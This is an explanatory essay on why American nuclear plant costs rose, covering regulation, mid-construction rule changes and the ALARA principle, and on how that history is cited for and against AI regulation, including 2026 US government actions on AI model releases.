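| South Korea | about $3,500 (begun 1972) | $1,762–$2,061 (begun 2008–13) |
| China | about $5,180 (Daya Bay, 1987) | about $1,300 (latest Hualong One units) |

*Cost per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Japan's much more expensive early demonstration plants are not included.*

The Chinese figures come from a 2025 study by Liu, He, Qiu and Kammen. According to Pielke, they found that the share of Chinese-made components predicted a plant's cost better than any other variable, and that those components cost about half as much as imports. China's state-owned developers also carried experience from one project to the next. These are plausible reasons for the fall in cost, but the share of domestic parts grew over the same decades as the industry's size and experience, so their effects are hard to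 separate.

The Asian figures are also uncertain. Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently verified cost data from China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing. The Korean costs came from the national nuclear utility, and Koomey and colleagues note that nobody has audited them independently. Gilbert and colleagues found that the 2016 paper gives different counts of Korean reactors, ranging from 24 to 28, and suspect that some of the costs are estimates for unfinished plants.

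The sides in this dispute agree that the American increase was unusually steep, and they largely agree that costs also rose elsewhere. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, studied seven countries and found that costs went from falling rapidly to rising rapidly in the late 1960s and 1970s. American regulators cannot have directly caused the whole pattern. But other governments were also tightening their rules as reactors became larger and more complex, so regulation could still have been a common cause.

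### Strict rules and changing rules

"Regulation" in this debate can mean the level of safety a plant must reach, or changes to the requirements during construction. Either can raise costs without the other. A very strict rule that stays the same for twenty years makes every plant expensive, but builders can plan for it and improve with practice. Even a modest new rule can be costly if it takes effect after the concrete has set.

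Nordhaus is mainly concerned with the level of safety. In *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, he argues that the greatest costs come from the reactors' design. His example is the EPR, a recent French design with two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, which needs roughly twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as earlier commercial reactors. He thinks the EPR would never be as cheap as the older French plants, however many were built.

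Potter and Pielke put more weight on changes during construction, and experience in other countries lends them some support. According to IFP, every country with nuclear power has adopted the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", so the principle alone cannot explain why American plants cost so much more. France handled changes differently while building its main fleet. The head of its national utility recalled that the company saved engineers' proposed improvements for the next series and changed nothing in the current one.

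The US Navy is another useful comparison because it combines strict safety standards with stable designs. It fixed the requirements for its Virginia-class nuclear submarines early and had completed half of the design when construction began, compared with a tenth for the previous class. The first submarine still cost 50% more than planned, at about $2.8 billion, but the builders eventually reduced the cost to less than $2 billion, in 2004 dollars. Potter does not conclude that stable rules would make nuclear power cheap, because nuclear ships have always cost more than conventional ones.

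The distinction affects what reform could achieve. Pielke wants Congress to require regulators to find a substantial hazard before ordering a design change during construction. That might have prevented some of the rework after Three Mile Island, but it would do little about the cost of an EPR's second containment structure. To reduce that cost, governments would have to accept a different level of protection, and Potter doubts the public would agree.

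### What the extra safety was worth

None of these cost breakdowns measures how much safety the money bought. Nordhaus argues that it bought little, because reactors were already very safe. About 2 million people around Three Mile Island received an average dose of 2 millirem in the accident, roughly a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, even though the plant lacked the systems that regulators later required.

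But some of the early rules had serious gaps. According to IFP, designers did not consider earthquakes until a utility proposed a reactor near the San Andreas fault, and regulators wrote tornado requirements only after receiving an application for a site where tornadoes were common. Experts also thought a meltdown was extremely unlikely until one happened after relatively few years of reactor operation. Gilbert and colleagues cite estimated costs of $259 billion for the Chernobyl accident and $166 billion for Fukushima, so a rule that made such an accident even slightly less likely could be worth a large expense.

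Judging a rule requires knowing how much it reduced the chance or severity of an accident, as well as what it cost. For the aircraft-impact rule, that means estimating how likely an aircraft is to hit a reactor, whether the older containment would have failed, and how much harm the release would have done.

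## How the nuclear case is used in arguments about AI regulation

Writers on AI policy seem not to cite the MIT study directly. Its findings have reached them through popular histories of nuclear power. One example is *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence about how AI might develop. To explain why American costs rose, Heninger refers readers to Potter and to Jason Crawford, a writer in the progress studies movement. Potter's account for IFP draws on the MIT study, while Crawford relies on a book by Jack Devanney.

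Arguments about AI regulation leave out much of the study's detail. Heninger writes that ever stricter safety rules caused the cost of new plants "to increase dramatically", but does not mention poor management or the general slowdown in construction productivity.

### Devanney's ratchet

Crawford (2021) summarises Devanney's *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020). Devanney, whose company ThorCon develops reactors, argues that nuclear power is expensive because regulators exaggerate the danger of small doses of radiation. American rules assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to a person's total dose, with no safe level. Devanney replies that cells repair damaged DNA, so a dose spread over years does much less harm than the same dose received at once.

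If every dose of radiation does some harm, there is always a reason to reduce it further. Regulators therefore require exposure to be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. According to Devanney, they consider a precaution reasonable as long as nuclear power still costs about as much as other electricity. If an engineer makes reactors cheaper, regulators can ask for more safety measures until the saving is gone. Under such a rule, nuclear power could never become cheaper than other electricity.

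Devanney thinks this happened in the 1970s. Oil prices tripled between 1969 and 1973, utilities wanted reactors quickly, and nuclear companies stopped resisting new requirements. Coal prices also rose but could fall again, while the nuclear rules stayed in place. In Crawford's words, "regulation is a ratchet". The NRC had little reason to loosen the rules, because it got no credit for approving a plant but took the blame for an accident. It also charged applicants for the hours it spent reviewing their designs.

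Crawford repeats Devanney's example of the Sequoyah plant, where a 1974 government study found 23 cases in which new requirements forced builders to add components or tear them out and rebuild them. Construction began in 1968 with a budget of $300 million, and the plant opened in 1981, eight years late, at a cost of $1.7 billion. These figures appear not to be adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose about 2.6-fold over that period, so the real increase was much smaller.

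The book also blames the industry. Companies promised that a serious accident would happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but three happened in under 15,000. Their quality checks focused on paperwork rather than the finished product, and some firms profited from unnecessary clean-up contracts.

Devanney's own figures suggest that ALARA need not make reactors expensive, because South Korea follows the same principle and was still building plants for about $2.50 per watt in 2013. Crawford found Devanney's book compelling but said he did not yet know enough to evaluate it fully. He wanted to know how much of the cost came from financing and how sensitive it was to interest rates, and he noted that the book left out the role of utilities with guaranteed profits.

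### A warning, a precedent and a model

Some opponents of strict AI rules cite the nuclear ratchet as a warning. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argued that existing institutions might hold back AI for about 50 years by gradually tightening their rules. He thought a much longer pause would probably require a worldwide police state.

Heninger replied in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, using the same history to reach a more hopeful conclusion. He suggests that someone told in 1978 that the United States would not complete any newly started reactor until 2023 might have predicted a nuclear war or an economic collapse. Instead, regulation made reactors uneconomical while the rest of the economy kept growing. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission had expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but its share has stayed at about 20%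 since the late 1980s. Heninger concludes that governments could stop a dangerous kind of AI without wrecking society.

Barnett and Heninger therefore agree that regulation can stop a valuable technology, and disagree about whether it should stop AI.

Academic work more often treats nuclear regulation as a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons and arms control. Those on domestic safety mostly recommend adapting nuclear practice, for example by requiring developers to show that risks stay below a set threshold. The review does not discuss the rise in construction costs. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to advanced AI, because an accident could cause more damage than the responsible company could pay for. In the US, the Price-Anderson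 Act of 1957 limits companies' liability for nuclear accidents, so government intervention has helped the nuclear industry as well as burdening it.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) accept much of the warning about overregulation but reject the conclusion that governments should leave AI alone. They write that overregulating nuclear energy "arguably" had disastrous consequences. But they point out that nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons, and that powerful AI may have comparable military uses. If it does, governments will eventually regulate it, and they are likely to do it badly if they are unprepared. Winter and Bullock want governments to hire experts and collect information now, and to avoid heavy restrictions until these are clearly necessary.

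The warning about AI depends on four claims:

- Regulation raised the cost of nuclear plants.
- That cost stopped utilities from building them, rather than weak demand, high interest rates or cheap gas.
- Rules for AI would work in a similar way.
- The lost benefits would be greater than the harm prevented.

Regulation did raise nuclear costs, although its share is uncertain.

### Whether high costs stopped construction

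Historians treat the rise in costs and the decline of the industry as separate questions. *Uranium Triangle* lists Eash-Gates and colleagues among the works on costs and cites other authors on the decline.

The slowdown in electricity demand in the 1970s was clearly part of the reason utilities cancelled reactors, and they would have cancelled some even if costs had stayed the same. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a US agency that would approve advanced AI models, uses nuclear power as an example of approval rules stifling an industry, but adds in a note that stagnant electricity generation may have been another key factor.

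High interest rates hurt nuclear plants more than power plants that are quicker to build, because a reactor's owner borrows for years before selling any electricity. But the effect of interest rates is hard to separate from the effect of regulation, because rules that delay construction also increase the interest the owner owes.

Weak demand cannot explain why nuclear power has not grown since 2000. According to Pielke, electricity generation from natural gas more than tripled in that time while nuclear generation stayed flat. Companies that wanted new power chose gas plants, which are cheap to build, though their fuel can be expensive. Pielke attributes much of the difference in growth to federal rules that treat the two industries unequally.

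Nuclear power might have struggled against gas even without those rules. AI Impacts estimates that electricity from a new American reactor costs $150 per megawatt-hour, of which construction accounts for $120. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. At that price, construction would add $30 and the total would fall to $60. AI Impacts puts coal at $70 to $160 and gas at $40 to $70, so electricity from a reactor built at Korean prices would be cheaper than coal but only roughly match gas. This calculation assumes that better regulation could remove the whole difference between the two countries, including any part that comes from wages, management or suppliers.

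Other countries' experience shows that costs alone did not decide the future of nuclear power. Costs rose in France too, but the government had launched a large nuclear programme after the 1973 oil crisis, without a parliamentary debate, and nuclear power came to supply about 70% of the country's electricity. Italy shut its four reactors after a referendum following the Chernobyl accident, and Germany chose to close its plants after Fukushima. High costs were probably a major reason for the American halt, particularly after 2000, but a government determined to build could have continued despite them.

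### Whether AI rules would raise costs in the same way

In the MIT study, safety work raised costs largely by slowing construction crews. While workers wait for an inspector, the owner keeps paying them. AI developers can avoid much of this cost because a model is a file they can copy, so testers can examine one copy while engineers work on the next version. *Certified Safe* notes that most experiments on models take much less time than a flight test or a clinical trial.

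Waiting hurts AI companies mainly by making them release later. *Certified Safe* observes that no AI developer's lead lasts longer than a year, so even a delay of a few months could matter. The closest nuclear equivalent is the interest that builds up during a delay.

AI companies can also spread the cost of documentation more easily. Nuclear builders have to document parts and work for every new plant, while an AI company can document a model once and offer it to millions of people. The burden depends on what the rules require. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. A full approval process would require far more, and small companies would find it hardest to afford.

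However, experience can make approval faster. The median time the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to review a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, according to *Certified Safe*, even though the agency approved many more drugs.

Rule changes during construction did some of the greatest damage to nuclear projects. AI developers can often change a finished model with further training or add filters around it, which is much easier than moving pipes through a concrete wall. But a new rule about training data could force a company to train a model again from the start, which would be expensive. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that training a single advanced model could cost $1 billion by 2027.

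An industry risks losing skills mainly if development stops. Nuclear companies lost experienced workers after orders largely stopped, which made later plants harder to build. AI Impacts expects a similar loss in a long AI pause, as money and talent move to other industries. Ordinary safety rules would not have this effect while companies continued to train models.

Devanney's criticism of ALARA may apply more directly. *Certified Safe* mentions proposals to reduce AI risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". If regulators judged what was practicable by what companies could afford, they could demand more each time AI became cheaper. Devanney proposed a fixed radiation limit for nuclear power, but a fixed limit for AI would be hard to define. US aviation rules cap the expected number of casualties from certain hazards of a space launch at 0.0001, but nobody has a reliable way to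 calculate a comparable figure for an AI model.

Requiring strict proof of safety could amount to a ban. Winter and Bullock argue that if developers had to prove advanced AI harmless before building it, they could not build it for the foreseeable future. Nuclear companies faced a milder version of this problem. According to Crawford, they could not build even a test reactor without a licence, and could not get a licence until they had answered questions that a test reactor would have settled. AI developers can at least test a model before releasing it, unless the rules also restrict training.

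Data centres resemble reactors more closely than AI models do, because crews build them on site with concrete, cables and cooling equipment. A requirement added halfway through construction could cause the same kind of rework. But most proposals for AI safety rules concern models. Nuclear regulation may affect data centres more directly through their electricity supply. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) reports that AI companies hope to obtain 5 to 50 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2028 and are pressing for faster deployment. The institute opposes weakening nuclear rules to meet that demand.

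Nuclear plants became more expensive as utilities built more of them, whereas AI is getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a rule that made AI ten times as expensive would set developers back by about eleven months.

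This comparison is limited because Epoch's estimate covers the cost of matching an existing level of performance, while training the most advanced models has become more expensive. According to Crawford, nuclear costs were also falling until about 1970, so a favourable trend can reverse. Cheaper computing does not help a company that lacks permission to release its model.

### Rules that change without warning

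Recent events in the United States suggest that unpredictable rules may be a closer parallel between nuclear power and AI than inspectors or paperwork. In spring 2026 the Trump administration proposed a light-touch national framework for AI. Within a couple of months, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug".

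In June an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of another model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

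As with backfitting, the companies had already invested in a product when the government changed the conditions for selling it. But Anthropic's models were unavailable for only 19 days, while nuclear licensing stopped for about two years after the *Calvert Cliffs* decision. It is also too early to know whether the uncertainty has made AI more expensive to develop.

Keeping AI rules fixed would create a different problem, because the technology changes so quickly. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock therefore want agencies to be able to update definitions quickly, but that flexibility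 could make the rules less predictable. They also suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model reaching a dangerous capability. This would reduce the conflict because companies would know in advance what might change and when.

AI regulation has not moved only toward stricter rules so far. The government abandoned the Biden-era reporting proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Nuclear rules can loosen too. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) reported in July that the federal government had directed the NRC to revise its licensing rules extensively to make its work faster and more consistent. This is still consistent with Devanney's point that rules are hard to remove, since the effort came about half a century after the costs rose.

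### Weighing the benefits against the harm

AI Impacts estimates what the United States lost by making nuclear power too expensive. Heninger assumes that nuclear power replaces coal or gas for 20% of the country's electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. Saving $20 per megawatt-hour compared with coal would be worth $16 billion a year.

| Fuel replaced | Saving on electricity | Climate damage avoided | Early deaths avoided |
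|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | $16 billion | about $30 billion | about 20,000 |
| Natural gas | little or none | about $20 billion | about 2,000 |

*Benefits per year.*

The choice of fuel greatly affects the estimate, and coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% to 20% between 2010 and 2022. The estimate also uses nuclear power's past safety record, much of which comes from plants operating under strict rules. Looser rules might have made accidents more likely. Even so, air pollution kills so many people that the rules would have had to prevent a lot of harm to justify keeping coal plants open.

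The same calculation is much harder for AI, because people disagree about the danger of building it and the danger of going without it. AI Impacts quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. But he also sees a more than 50% chance that, without AI, people will be dead or societies in severe decline within a century. Heninger thinks the second figure is far too high, because other industries would keep advancing and governments could still address problems such as biological weapons.

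Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that even if nuclear power is overregulated, that does not settle what AI companies should have to do. If a company might kill everyone, he thinks it is reasonable to require a safety case at least as detailed as a nuclear plant's, and to have a neutral third party check it. In reply to arguments for broad restrictions, Winter and Bullock say that AI might also prevent catastrophes such as pandemics, and that research would continue in authoritarian countries. Carlsmith accepts that foreign competition complicates the case for domestic limits, and considers international agreement the harder problem.
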